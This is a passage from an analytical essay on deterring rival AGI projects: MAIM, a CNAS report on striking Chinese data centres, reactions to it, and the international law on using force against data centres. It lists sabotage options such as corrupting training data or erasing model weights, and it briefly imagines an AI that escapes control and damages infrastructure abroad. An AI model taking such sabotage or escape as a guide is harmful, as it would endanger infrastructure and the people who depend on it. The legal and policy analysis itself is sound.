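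Journalists have quoted passages on military action, and their articles show how easily an analysis of options can turn into a recommendation. In *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, Wilkins (2026) reports Stokes as writing that a "laggard state", meaning any state that has fallen behind, *could* try to sabotage the leading state's AGI systems by infiltration or cyberattack. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes almost the same words but introduces them with the claim that the United States *should* do so.

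In the quoted passages, Stokes ranks the options by risk. Cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation", partly because states have come to treat them as normal conduct short of war. Kinetic attack is "the final option" and carries the greatest danger of escalation. Bombing would also cross a threshold that the United States and China have never crossed. The order resembles the MAIM ladder, but Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want neither side to gain sole control of superintelligence, while Stokes asks what the United States might do to keep China from getting ahead.

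At an online event about the report on 3 September, Stokes said that the Department of Defense, the National Security Agency and other bodies should begin to assess what intelligence they would need to justify such measures. He compared the task to the early nuclear age, when officials learned how the weapons worked and used the science to develop policy. In the report he also says that agencies would have to decide which facilities to attack and with what weapons, and weigh the risk of a general war. He considers a Chinese lead a real danger even though American models are some months ahead, because China could make a surprise breakthrough, for instance through its work on robots.

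Stealing the technology would be a less violent response to a Chinese AGI breakthrough than a strike. Stokes thinks China's alleged theft of American intellectual property would justify it, but notes that for decades US intelligence agencies have not been organised to collect technological secrets. Theft would also end China's lead, since both countries would then have AGI.

### The Chinese reply

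Global Times, a Chinese newspaper owned by the Communist Party's *People's Daily*, replied within days. Its editorial called talk of armed force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism" and said that China would not let "this fantasy succeed". It noted that both countries have nuclear weapons and that Stokes had acknowledged the danger of escalation. The newspaper argued that the global digital order will collapse if governments can label any country's supercomputers, chip plants or power grids a strategic threat.

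The editorial focuses on CNAS's links with the US government. Kurt Campbell, one of the think tank's founders, later coordinated Indo-Pacific policy at the White House, and the editorial warns that ideas from the report could likewise enter official policy. A commentary on the Chinese-language news site Huaqiao Wang conceded that a think-tank report is not a government decision, but said that discussing such strikes openly poisons the atmosphere.

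Global Times calls the proposal a "preemptive strike", which sounds more defensible than the preventive strike Stokes discusses. The reply is also an early indication of how MAIM's common knowledge might work in practice. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope that a rival will act with more restraint if it hears that others are ready to sabotage its projects. The Chinese newspaper treated one think-tank author's discussion of a possible strike as evidence of American aggression. The editorial does not show what Chinese leaders think, but nothing in it suggests that the threat would persuade them to slow down.

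Some Americans also objected. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a Washington watchdog group, warned of "a shooting war between two nuclear armed powers". He thought it reckless to attack data centres because of how China might or might not use them. TechRadar asked whether China would then be justified in bombing American data centres, and how anyone would verify that China had AGI. A Chinese official who feared an American lead could use Stokes's reasoning equally well, so it offers no obvious answer to the first question.

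### Would leaders believe the threat, and act on it?

Of these proposals, MAIM has been examined most closely because it predicts how states will behave. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, breaks the argument into three premises that lead to two conclusions. The first premise is that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence.

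Several writers doubt that the loss would be so complete. An article in Lawfare, an American journal of law and national security, expresses uncertainty about the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's prediction that AGI could make nuclear deterrence worthless. One reason it gives is that nuclear weapons are such simple machines. The first ones contained no computing equipment, which leaves a hostile AI little to interfere with. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum also question in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) whether the winner of a race could dominate the losers completely. They see more promise in international cooperation, perhaps with carefully designed deterrence.

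However, Delaney's claim is about what Chinese leaders will expect, and leaders can act on a mistaken belief. In *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, the American research organisation RAND found the odds of a preventive attack highest "if leaders believe that AGI will cause explosive growth and decisive military advantages", as quoted by the newsletter Import AI. The odds rise further if leaders expect the change to be rapid and the first country's lead to last. Import AI concludes that telling governments how powerful AGI could be seems plainly right but may also make them more likely to attack.

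#### Where the red line lies

A government making a deterrent threat has to specify what the other side must not do. Instruments can detect a nuclear test, but AI systems improve gradually and are better at some tasks than others. Mitre and Predd, in *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, call the threshold "unknown, potentially unknowable". Two governments could therefore disagree in good faith about whether one of them had crossed it.

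Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang pay special attention to "intelligence recursion", when AI systems do AI research themselves and each generation speeds up work on the next. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Adam Khoja defended MAIM against its critics, arguing that deterrence can work without an exact red line and that rivals can clarify the line through dialogue. Nuclear powers have lived with vague red lines for decades.

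This answer is reasonable if the aim is to make a government cautious, since a state that does not know where the line is may stop well short of it, but it gives little help to an official who must decide whether to approve an attack. Intelligence recursion is also a matter of degree, because researchers hand over their work to AI one task at a time.

#### What outsiders can see

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of MIRI describe four possible futures. In one, which they call "threat of sabotage", countries slow one another's AI progress through sabotage or the threat of it. Barnett and Scher doubt that this would be stable, since it depends on how well states can monitor foreign projects and how easily they can disrupt them. They prefer an internationally agreed halt.

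Defenders of MAIM reply that the largest projects are hard to hide because they need enormous sites and many employees, some of whom leak information, and because foreign intelligence services watch them closely. Satellite images and permits reveal the buildings, but not what the machines are running or whether a new training method has made the same chips far more productive. A spy inside the company might know, but a government would then be considering war based on a few secret sources.

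#### Whether an attack would stop the project

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND responded to MAIM in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). They dispute the comparison with nuclear deterrence and doubt that sabotage could reliably stop a rival's AI development. Nuclear retaliation deters an attacker who knows it will lose its cities, even if retaliation can't prevent the attack, whereas sabotage deters only if the developer expects it to work. A developer with computing at many sites can lose one and continue, as the opening section's figures for OpenAI suggest. In the quantitative model in *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI*, even extensive attacks on computing would delay a country by roughly one to five years.

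Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang can accept a delay of that length, because a saboteur can strike again and a developer who expects repeated setbacks may prefer to negotiate. This reasoning applies better to cyberattacks, which a state can repeat fairly easily, than to missile strikes, each of which could start a war.

A finished model is a set of numbers that its owner can copy and store elsewhere, so an attack after training has ended removes only some of the machines that run it. The evidence that a rival has AGI will be strongest once the system exists and its owner has had time to copy it. A government that wants to strike before then must rely on a forecast, because a strike may be nearly useless by the time good evidence is available.

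*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) starts from the same weakness but proposes the opposite policy of making the AI industry resilient enough to survive an attack. The proposal draws on developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry, such as forces that could survive a first strike. A rival has little reason to launch an attack that cannot stop the project. MAIM, by contrast, depends on AI projects remaining vulnerable, so a government cannot fully pursue both strategies.

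#### Whether a leader would risk war over a forecast

As a rough calculation, a strike makes sense only if *p* × *s* × *L* is greater than *W*, where *p* is the chance that the rival's project would otherwise bring it dominance, *s* is the chance that a strike would prevent this, *L* is the loss from being dominated, and *W* is the expected loss from the conflict that the strike might cause. If *p* is 20% and *s* is 50%, *L* must be more than ten times *W*. If the only harm from the strike is a 5% chance of nuclear war, the leader would have to regard domination by the rival as more than half as bad as nuclear war to justify striking.

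Some leaders might believe that. *W* is much smaller on the lower steps of the ladder, which also explains why Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect rivals to rely on those steps. For missile strikes, history favours the sceptics. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but did not. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and in Syria in 2007, but neither country had nuclear weapons to respond with. A threat to bomb data centres is therefore most credible against states that cannot hit back hard, which are not the states MAIM is mainly meant to restrain.

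### Who would give the order, and on what evidence

Yudkowsky's proposal has the most definite trigger, which is an intelligence report that a state outside the agreement is building a cluster of chips that the agreement forbids. Outsiders can check this more easily than a claim about what a model can do, since a large cluster needs land, buildings and a lot of electricity. But the article does not say how certain the intelligence must be, who would assess it, or whether the accused state would get a warning and time to comply. It also does not say whether the members would decide on a strike together or each could act alone.

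Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang write about "states" and "leaders" and do not say which office should make the decision. This matters because an intelligence service might carry out the early steps on their escalation ladder and the armed forces the later ones, under separate rules of approval. An intelligence chief could start a covert operation as a limited measure, and the rival's response could then leave the head of government with a crisis that nobody had decided to risk. *Superintelligence Strategy* also does not set a standard of proof for moving from one step to the next.

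Stokes comes closest to treating evidence as a separate question, since he wants agencies to establish what they would need to know before a crisis, but he leaves the answer to them. Neither his recommendations nor the passages quoted in the press specify who would order a strike or mention a role for Congress. They also don't specify who would challenge the intelligence, although the agencies that gather it may also propose the attack.

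In Arden's case, these gaps would appear at the first meeting. The intelligence service reports that Corvia will probably have a decisive system within a year. The head of government would have to ask what "probably" means, which observations support it, what else could explain them, and whether destroying the site would end the project or only delay it. Officials could rehearse that conversation in the scenario exercise that CNAS recommends, provided that someone is assigned to argue that the forecast is wrong.

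## When international law permits force against data centres in another state

Even a forecast that survived such questioning would not give Arden a legal ground for a strike. *Operation Epic Fury and the International Law on the Use of Force* (Carnegie Endowment, 2026) points out that a state that uses force has to show that an exception to the UN Charter's ban applies.

### The prohibition and the three exceptions

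Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states from using or threatening force against another state's territory or independence. A missile fired at a data centre abroad falls under the ban even if a private company owns the building. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, said in a 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons that a state may not declare itself ready to use force if using it would be unlawful. This creates a difficulty for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), because an official threat to launch a preventive missile strike would breach the Charter if the strike itself would.

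In the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, American legal scholars Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen list three exceptions to the ban on using force against another state: consent, authorisation by the UN Security Council, and self-defence.

Consent must come from the government of the state where the strike will take place, and the attacker must stay within the terms of that consent. If Corvia's government asked Arden to destroy a data centre whose developers had lost control of a model, Arden could do so without breaching Article 2(4), but the company's agreement alone would not be enough.

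States might also try to consent in advance. A draft treaty on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* takes this approach. Under its *Article XII*, the parties would agree that necessary and proportionate "Protective Actions" against a superintelligence project, including military ones, are not aggression. The draft also allows action against states that never joined, but a treaty cannot take away the rights of a state that has not accepted it, so the draft has to rely on self-defence against those states.

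The Security Council's powers are wider. Under Article 39 it may determine that a situation is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. Under Article 42 it may then authorise military action if it considers that sanctions and other peaceful measures would be inadequate. A "threat to the peace" need not involve an armed attack, so the Council could lawfully authorise force against a dangerous AI project before anyone was harmed. However, a resolution needs nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member. The two leading AI powers, the United States and China, are permanent members and could veto a strike on their own projects, so in practice the Council could authorise one only against a smaller country's project.

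That leaves self-defence. Article 51 preserves the "inherent right" of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", until the Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace. A state that relies on it must report to the Council immediately. It may also help another victim that asks for help, which lawyers call collective self-defence. Customary law, meaning rules that grow out of what states do in the belief that the law requires or permits it, adds two conditions. Force must be necessary, so that no peaceful alternative would work. It must also be proportionate, which here means no greater than the defence requires. (The rule of the same name in the law of armed conflict is a separate test.)

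### Armed attack and imminence

"Armed attack" is a narrower term than "use of force". In Nicaragua v. United States (1986), the ICJ limited it to the gravest forms of force and held that merely arming or supplying rebels did not qualify. The US government instead claims a right of self-defence against any unlawful use of force. A training run meets neither standard, because running calculations inside one's own country involves no force against anyone.

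Arden would therefore have to rely on an attack that has not yet happened. Some lawyers take the word "occurs" literally and reject this. The United States and other governments accept self-defence against an imminent attack. The usual starting point is the case of the *Caroline*, an American steamboat that British forces destroyed in 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the US Secretary of State, wrote that Britain had to show a necessity of self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". A strike that officials had rehearsed for months would be hard to reconcile with that standard.

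Some governments consider this too strict for an age of missiles and secret weapons programmes. The US State Department's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026) lists other factors: how destructive the weapon is, how the other state has behaved, and whether there will be another chance to stop the threat. A footnote adds that the last effective opportunity to prevent a nuclear attack may come before a hostile state has the weapon. The department cites, for this list, principles published in 2012 by Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office. Those principles concerned attacks by non-state actors such as terrorist groups. Applying them to a government that has never attacked goes considerably further than applying them to a group that has already attacked and may do so again without warning.

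The broader reading relaxes the timing requirement, but its more careful versions still require evidence that someone intends to attack. Preventive self-defence also drops the need for such evidence, and most states and international lawyers regard it as unlawful. According to Just Security's *On the State Department Memorandum “Operation Epic Fury and International Law”*, the US government has never adopted the theory. That is a fair account of its formal legal positions, although President George W. Bush's 2002 security strategy came close when it called for action against emerging threats before they were fully formed.

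### Osirak

The closest precedent for a strike on a rival's AI project is probably Israel's attack on Osirak, a nuclear reactor near Baghdad, on 7 June 1981. Israel believed that Iraq would use the reactor to make nuclear weapons and said it had acted in self-defence. On 19 June, the UN Security Council, including the United States, voted unanimously for *Resolution 487 (1981)*, which condemned the attack as a "clear violation of the Charter".

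Just Security's article quotes the American explanation of that vote. The United States said that there was no evidence Iraq had launched or was planning an attack, and that a state's "military capacity to injure or even to destroy another State" was not a sufficient ground for force. This reasoning fits AI closely, because Arden also fears a capacity that Corvia does not yet have. Arden could reply that losing a nuclear monopoly is bearable and a rival's permanent AI lead is not, but that is an argument for changing the rule. The Council imposed no sanctions on Israel, so the precedent is much stronger as a statement of law than as a deterrent.

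### The strikes on Iran

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear and missile programmes on 13 June 2025, and American aircraft bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. The United States claimed to be acting in collective self-defence of Israel in the US Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 June 2025* (2025). Its stated aim was to destroy Iran's capacity to enrich uranium, which sounds preventive, but it also described the bombing as part of an armed conflict in which Iran had already fired hundreds of missiles at Israel. Iran called the claim "legally unfounded" in a letter circulated by the United Nations (2025).

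Several Council members condemned Israel's attack on the day it began, according to *Jus ad Bellum Under Strain* (2025), an article on the international-law blog Opinio Juris. Most international lawyers were also critical, though a few were not. Just Security's *The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran* (2026) reports that Michael Schmitt, an American scholar of the law of war, was open to treating the June attack as lawful anticipatory self-defence. The article itself instead defends the attack as part of Israel's response to a continuing war waged by Iran-backed armed groups.

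The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. Israel's ambassador told the Security Council that day that they had acted to stop "an existential threat before it became irreversible", as PassBlue's *UN Security Council Falls Short of Fully Condemning US-Israeli Attack on Iran* (2026) reports. President Trump said that Iran was going to attack first, but his government's written justifications did not make that claim. The US Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 10 March 2026* (2026) describes the campaign as the latest stage of an ongoing conflict. In April the US State Department's legal adviser, Reed Rubinstein, said that the government was not relying on a claim that an Iranian attack was imminent. He argued that the earlier conflict had never ended, so the United States did not need to show again that force was necessary and proportionate, although he thought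 it was both.

Just Security's critique of the statement is persuasive on the main point. The existence of an armed conflict determines whether the rules on how to fight apply, not who was entitled to use force, just as earlier fighting in eastern Ukraine did not make Russia's 2022 invasion lawful. Even the capture of one soldier can create an armed conflict, so on Rubinstein's theory one such capture could remove the need to justify a war. Trump himself had declared the June war over, and Rubinstein identified no Iranian attack on either country since then. Omani mediators had also expected talks to continue the following week, so it is hard to claim that force was the only choice left.

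Other governments were more forgiving than the lawyers. Canada and Australia supported the February strikes. Britain, France and Germany said only that they had not taken part, according to Just Security's *International Reactions to Military Strikes on Iran* (2026), although France later criticised the operation's legality. Spain's prime minister rejected "the unilateral military action", as WBHM's *Here’s how world leaders are reacting to the US-Israel strikes on Iran* (2026) reports, and Italy later rejected the operation's legality. China and Russia condemned the operation, while the African Union condemned both the strikes and Iran's response. Belgium's foreign minister conceded that the operation did not comply with international norms but called it justified for global security.

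The Just Security article on these reactions describes a return of the idea that force can be "illegal but legitimate", and perhaps of an older right of self-preservation that most lawyers thought the Charter had replaced. Neither amounts to a new legal exception. A minister who says that law is not the only consideration has not claimed that the law permits the strike. The sympathy also had causes specific to Iran, whose government had massacred thousands of protesters in January and threatened its neighbours. A state that bombed a foreign technology company's computers could not count on the same sympathy, and it could use Rubinstein's theory only if the two countries had already been fighting.

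### Could advanced AI be an imminent threat?

Hendrycks and Khoja make the best case for treating a bid for AI dominance as grounds for self-defence. They argue that a state with sole control of superintelligence could leave its rivals defenceless, and that the rivals could not rely on its promises of peace. If AI systems took over AI research, that state might also advance too fast for anyone to respond later. They conclude that a bid for dominance "can be considered an act of war" and that sabotage can be a proportionate defence. Under the State Department's point about the last effective opportunity, the time to act would be before the system is finished. The possibility that the state loses control of the system strengthens the case, because its peaceful intentions would then protect nobody.

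The first argument against the legality of such strikes is that a dangerous capability is not an attack. Corn and Jensen, writing for the Lieber Institute, think China's AI development is "extremely unlikely" to count as an imminent armed attack on the United States. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) says it is hard to imagine either country going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's "ostensibly harmless activity". That doubt is about how governments would behave, but the attacker would also have to point to that activity, a company training a model, when justifying the strike to the Security Council.

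The argument for striking also has no obvious limit, because any country that is behind could use it against any country ahead. Worse, once Arden begins preparing its missiles, Corvia faces an attack by identifiable forces within days, and has a much better claim to anticipatory self-defence than Arden had.

Under present law, the case against such strikes is clearly stronger. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that few people yet regard building superintelligence as a grave escalation, and they expect norms to change. They also compare sabotage under MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. The comparison is useful as a description of how states behave, but not as a legal precedent. The law would be less clear if an AI system had already escaped control and was damaging power grids or hospitals abroad. The harm would then be under way, though lawyers would dispute whether damage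 that no government ordered is an "armed attack".

### Cyber sabotage

Lawyers usually judge a cyber operation by its effects. If it destroys equipment or injures people as a bomb would, it is probably a use of force. Many lawyers think the Stuxnet worm, the standard example, was a use of force, but Corn and Jensen note that no state has said so. The table applies the same approach to an AI project. Its right-hand column gives probable answers because courts have not ruled on such cases.

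| Operation against a data centre | Probable legal position |
|---|---|
| Copying files without damaging them | Espionage, which international law does not generally forbid |
| Corrupting training data | Not a use of force, but possibly unlawful intervention |
| Taking the site offline for a day | Usually below the threshold, depending on who depends on it |
| Erasing a trained model permanently | Disputed, because the loss is large but nothing physical breaks |
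| Disabling the cooling so that chips burn out | Use of force, and possibly an armed attack if the damage is severe |

An operation below the threshold can still breach the rule against intervention, which forbids a state from coercing another on matters the other has the right to decide for itself. Corn and Jensen think the intended outcome matters more than who owns the data. Corrupting a data set merely to slow a project might therefore be lawful, while corrupting it to make Corvia abandon its national AI policy might be coercion. They conclude that a carefully designed operation could avoid breaking any rule.

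Other governments would disagree, because they hold that an intrusion into computers on their territory can breach their sovereignty even without coercion. A Lawfare article points out that AI is making it harder for states to avoid committing to a position on this question. As they start to treat training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) as national security assets, they want legal protection that they have so far resisted. A government that argues for such protection for its own systems will find it harder to justify sabotaging those in another state.

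If the sabotage would otherwise be unlawful, Arden might defend it as a countermeasure. A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act that the law excuses because it responds to an earlier breach by the other state. Its aim must be to make that state comply again, not to punish it. It must be proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible, and it may not involve force. The injured state should normally ask for compliance first and give notice, though it may skip the notice in an urgent case. Temporarily blocking a cluster's network links would be easier to defend than erasing its models.

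Arden has no earlier breach to respond to, because training a powerful model violates no general duty that Corvia owes to other countries. A treaty limiting training runs would change that. Without one, Arden could plead necessity, which requires no earlier breach but applies only if the operation is the sole way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. Even then, the plea cannot excuse a use of force.

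### A company's data centre in a third state

A state with a good claim of self-defence against one country still needs a separate ground for using force in another. When Iran hit Amazon's sites in the UAE and Bahrain, it used force against those two countries as well as harming an American company. Iran had taken a different view of a similar case in June 2025, after it fired missiles at Al Udeid, an American air base in Qatar. It told the Security Council that the strike was self-defence and posed no threat to Qatar, although the missiles landed on Qatari territory, according to Iran International's *Iran tells UN its strike on US base in Qatar was defensive* (2025).

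There can be legal grounds for force against a host state, because the UN General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression includes letting another state use one's territory to commit aggression against a third. Iran could therefore argue that a Gulf government which allowed American forces to attack from its bases had itself committed aggression. The argument is far weaker for a commercial data centre. Iran would have to show that the host government knowingly allowed the site to be used in the attack, and nobody has publicly shown that Amazon's Gulf sites did any military work.

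The law of neutrality also favours the host. Under a Hague Convention of 1907, a neutral state need not stop countries at war from using telegraph and telephone lines, including privately owned ones, if it treats both sides alike. By analogy, a host would not lose its neutrality just because a company's network carried military messages. It is unsettled how the rule applies to a data centre used to select targets for one side, since that goes beyond carrying messages.

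The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2817 (2026)*, adopted on 11 March 2026, described Iran's attacks on the Gulf states and Jordan as "armed attacks", found that they breached international law and affirmed those states' right to individual or collective self-defence. It did not mention data centres, but it deplored the targeting of "critical civilian infrastructure". Thirteen members voted in favour, and China and Russia abstained. The New Arab's *UN Security Council demands Iran halt attacks on Gulf states* reports that Iran's ambassador objected to a "blatant misuse" of the Council because the resolution did not mention the American and Israeli strikes. The resolution did not decide whether the war had begun lawfully.

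A host state in that position may demand that the attacks stop, claim compensation, shoot down incoming drones, take countermeasures and ask allies for help. It may strike the forces attacking it if necessary to prevent further attacks. It may not bomb a data centre in the attacker's country merely to punish the attacker, because the law forbids armed retaliation once there is no continuing attack to repel. Ukraine's "respond in kind" strikes are less problematic in this respect because Russia's attack was still going on. The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE Welcomes UN Security Council Adoption of Resolution Condemning Iran’s Attacks* stressed the right of self-defence, but the UAE had no duty to use it. Stein (2026) noted that three weeks into the war the Gulf states had not joined the fighting.

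Amazon's status as an American company gives the United States a weaker claim to self-defence than the host states have. In its 2003 *Oil Platforms* judgment, the ICJ declined to treat an attack on an American-owned tanker as an attack on the United States, because the ship flew another country's flag. An attack on an American-owned building on Emirati soil looks similar. The United States could still help the UAE defend itself if the UAE requested it.

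### Arden has six weeks

Suppose Arden's intelligence service reports that Corvia will finish training a model in six weeks, and that the model could disable the computers that run Arden's air defences. The countries are at peace, and Arden is considering a cruise missile strike on the data centre where the model is being trained.

Corvia refuses consent. Arden then asks the Security Council to determine that there is a threat to the peace under Article 39 and authorise force under Article 42, but Corvia's ally vetoes the resolution. The veto does not entitle Arden to act alone.

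Arden has not suffered an armed attack, so its case depends on whether an attack is imminent. The case fails under the *Caroline* formula because six weeks leave plenty of time for deliberation. On the broader reading, Arden can argue that the danger is grave and the chance to stop it is closing, but it still has no evidence that Corvia intends to attack.

Suppose Arden intercepts an order from Corvia's general staff to attack the air defences on the day the model is ready. Arden has a plausible claim of imminence on the broader reading, and the claim may satisfy the stricter reading as the day approaches. Necessity is then harder to show than imminence. If engineers can repair the weakness or disconnect the computers within four weeks, Arden does not need the missiles. It would also have to consider exposing the plan publicly or disrupting the cluster with a less violent cyber operation.

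If none of that would work, proportionality limits Arden to the force needed to stop this particular attack. It could not also destroy Corvia's other data centres or its chip industry. If Corvia has already copied a nearly finished model to another site, destroying the first one may not stop the attack, and the claim of necessity fails. Arden would have to report a strike to the Council immediately and would need evidence it was willing to show. The attack on the building would also have to comply with the law of armed conflict.

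Without the intercepted order, Arden would be acting on the forecast alone. Its missile strike would then be an armed attack on Corvia, and Corvia could lawfully use force in self-defence to stop further strikes.

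## When a data centre may be attacked during a war

Once Arden and Corvia are fighting, the law of armed conflict binds both equally, whichever broke the Charter. A commander who wants to strike Corvia's data centre, and the commander's lawyer, have the same duties as in any other war. Most of these duties are set out in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Russia and Ukraine are parties to it. Customary law holds Iran, Israel and the United States, which are not parties, to much the same rules on targets.

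### The two-part test

Article 52(2) of the Protocol sets two tests for a military objective, and the attacker must establish that the object meets both. The object must make "an effective contribution to military action" by its "nature, location, purpose or use", and destroying, capturing or neutralising it must offer "a definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time. An object that fails either test is a civilian object, which nobody may attack.

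Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* applies this test to the strikes of 1 March. Under its analysis, a data centre makes an effective contribution if it stores or processes military intelligence, supports the planning of operations or runs military AI, but not if it only holds personnel files on government park rangers. The US Defense Department's *Law of War Manual* says that the contribution need not be direct, while a study group of the International Law Association, a body of academic and practising lawyers, asked for a close connection between the object and the fighting. The Just Security analysis treats the threshold as fairly low and puts more weight on the second part of the test.

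To satisfy the second part, the commander must be able to name a concrete military gain, for instance that Corvian artillery will receive its targeting data hours late. In Just Security's *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target*, Michael Schmitt excludes gains that are only political, economic or psychological. The Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission blurred this limit when it described effective pressure to end a war as an obvious military advantage. Schmitt objects that this removes the word "military" from the test. He is right, because almost any civilian suffering puts some pressure on a government.

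A building's status can change from month to month. If Corvia trained a targeting model there last year but now runs it elsewhere, the past training does not make the building a target, because destroying the building would not deprive the army of the model. If the army moves out and does not plan to return, the building becomes a civilian object again. Intelligence that was accurate a month ago may therefore no longer justify a strike.

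The attacker must also apply the test to each object separately. In Schmitt's example, an army uses only some of the storage tanks at a fuel depot, and only those tanks can be military objectives. By the same reasoning, if an army rented one of the 18 buildings at a campus like New Carlisle, the other 17 would still be civilian objects. Ukraine likewise needed evidence about each of the Yandex sites at Sasovo, Kaluga and Vladimir, not just about Yandex as a company.

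Most authorities treat a single building as one object, so military use of any part makes the whole building a military objective. Schmitt supports a minority view, under which the rest of the building stays civilian if the attacker can identify and hit only the military part. Costa Rica goes further for computer networks and would assess each computer, cable or router on its own if an attacker can separate it from the whole. These differences matter mainly for cyberattacks, which, unlike missiles, can sometimes single out one rack among hundreds.

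### Contracts and future use

In Article 52(2), "use" means what the enemy does with an object now, and "purpose" means what it intends to do with it later. Iran justified its July attack in Bahrain by citing Amazon's services to American military intelligence. Just Security's analysis of the Amazon strikes finds that a contract for such services does not by itself make a data centre a target. The specific building attacked must serve the military or be certain to do so. If a contract were enough, every Amazon data centre would be a target, and Moffet and Travers, in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, count more than 900 in over 50 countries.

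Ronald Alcala and Hitoshi Nasu, who teach law at the US Military Academy, read "purpose" more broadly in the Lieber Institute's *Dual-Purpose Objects* (2026). They write that a contract for the military use of equipment can be enough to show what the enemy intends. The two positions differ less on contracts than they seem to. A contract that assigns a particular hall to the army is good evidence about that hall, but a framework agreement with a cloud company provides almost no evidence about any one building.

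Alcala and Nasu disagree more with Schmitt about whether a data centre's capacity for military use can make it a target. Alcala and Nasu suggest that powerful privately owned servers could qualify as targets even if no armed force is using them, because the enemy might turn to them for something like battlefield simulations. They add that nobody should presume such a site to be a target. Schmitt requires evidence reliable enough for a reasonable commander to conclude that the enemy will use the object, and he rules out relying on worst-case assumptions or the mere fact that it could be converted to military use.

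The choice between these readings is decisive for AI computing infrastructure because almost any large cluster could run military software. On the broader reading, a country's whole AI industry could become open to attack on the day it went to war. Schmitt's reading preserves some distinction between civilian and military objects. It would still allow Arden to attack before Corvia's army switched on a new model, provided Arden had seen, for example, an order to deploy it from that building the following week.

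### Doubt, and attacks made to find out

Under Article 52(3) of the Protocol, if it is unclear whether a normally civilian object is helping the enemy's forces, the attacker must presume that it is not. *Military objectives*, part of an online guide to cyber law from CCDCOE, a NATO-affiliated research centre in Estonia, collects the positions of several governments. France and the Czech Republic apply the presumption to computer systems. Germany applies it if substantive doubts remain after a careful assessment. Under the American manual, commanders are to presume that an object is protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

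None of these positions requires certainty. How much doubt a commander may accept depends on the value of the expected result, the chance of achieving it and the harm to civilians if the intelligence is wrong. The same evidence might therefore justify a strike on an isolated building with no civilian customers but not one on a public cloud site.

According to one account in Iranian state media, the aim of the March strikes was to identify what the data centres did for the enemy's forces. An attack for that purpose is unlawful, because the attacker must establish that an object is a military objective before attacking it. Finding army servers in the wreckage would not make the attack lawful, because the lawfulness of the decision depends on what the commander knew at the time.

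The Just Security analysis argues that Iran more likely attacked because the United States or another enemy *might* have been using the sites. In that case the strikes were still unlawful if Iran's doubt was too great. They also violated the ban on attacking civilian objects if the sites were neither in military use nor almost certain to be. Moffet and Travers conclude that the strikes were probably war crimes, because there is no public sign of military use. The Just Security analysis gives no final judgement because too few facts are public. Its caution is justified as long as Iran may have had unpublished intelligence. But if the state media's version is accurate, it is enough to show that the attack was unlawful.

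### Buildings that soldiers and civilians share

Lawfare points out that cloud companies often keep military and civilian data on the same machines, separated only by software such as access controls. Lawyers generally agree that a shared data centre is a military objective if the attacker has good evidence of its military use, but they disagree about the hospital records and bank servers inside it.

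The United States and Israel hold that if an attacker cannot damage only part of an object, the whole object is a target, so damage to its civilian parts does not count against the attack. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of armed conflict, holds that the attacker must still count that damage and try to reduce it, including damage to any servers the attacker can identify as purely civilian.

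The American and Israeli view is closer to the wording of the treaty. The proportionality rule refers to damage to "civilian objects", and if the whole building is a military objective, it is hard to find a civilian object inside it. The ICRC's view fits the aim of the rule better, especially where the army uses a small part of a large site, because under the American and Israeli view a single military server could remove an entire data centre from the proportionality calculation.

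Moffet and Travers are stricter than both. They argue that a missile strike on a shared data centre risks being indiscriminate even when the enemy's forces use the site, because the explosion cannot be confined to military servers. They rely on the Tallinn Manual, an expert study of how international law applies to cyber operations. The passage they cite concerns an attacker who disables a mostly civilian data centre when a more focused cyberattack was possible, so it gives them less support where no narrower method exists. If their argument applied in those cases too, it would come close to making shared data centres immune from attack, which would give armies a reason to share them with hospitals.

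### Precautions and warning

Article 57 of the Protocol requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target and to choose the means and timing that put civilians at least risk. They must call off the attack if they learn that the target is civilian or that the harm would be excessive. If several targets offer a similar advantage, they must choose the one likely to endanger civilians least.

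Satellite images do not show whose work a data centre is running, so a commander would normally need intercepted traffic, documents or a human source to verify the target. Just Security's analysis of the Amazon strikes mentions two more limited means of attack, where feasible: a cyber operation that cuts off the army's access to its data, or an attack confined to the area that houses military servers. On the American and Israeli view, the attacker need not choose these options merely to spare civilian servers in the same building, but must consider them if they would spare people.

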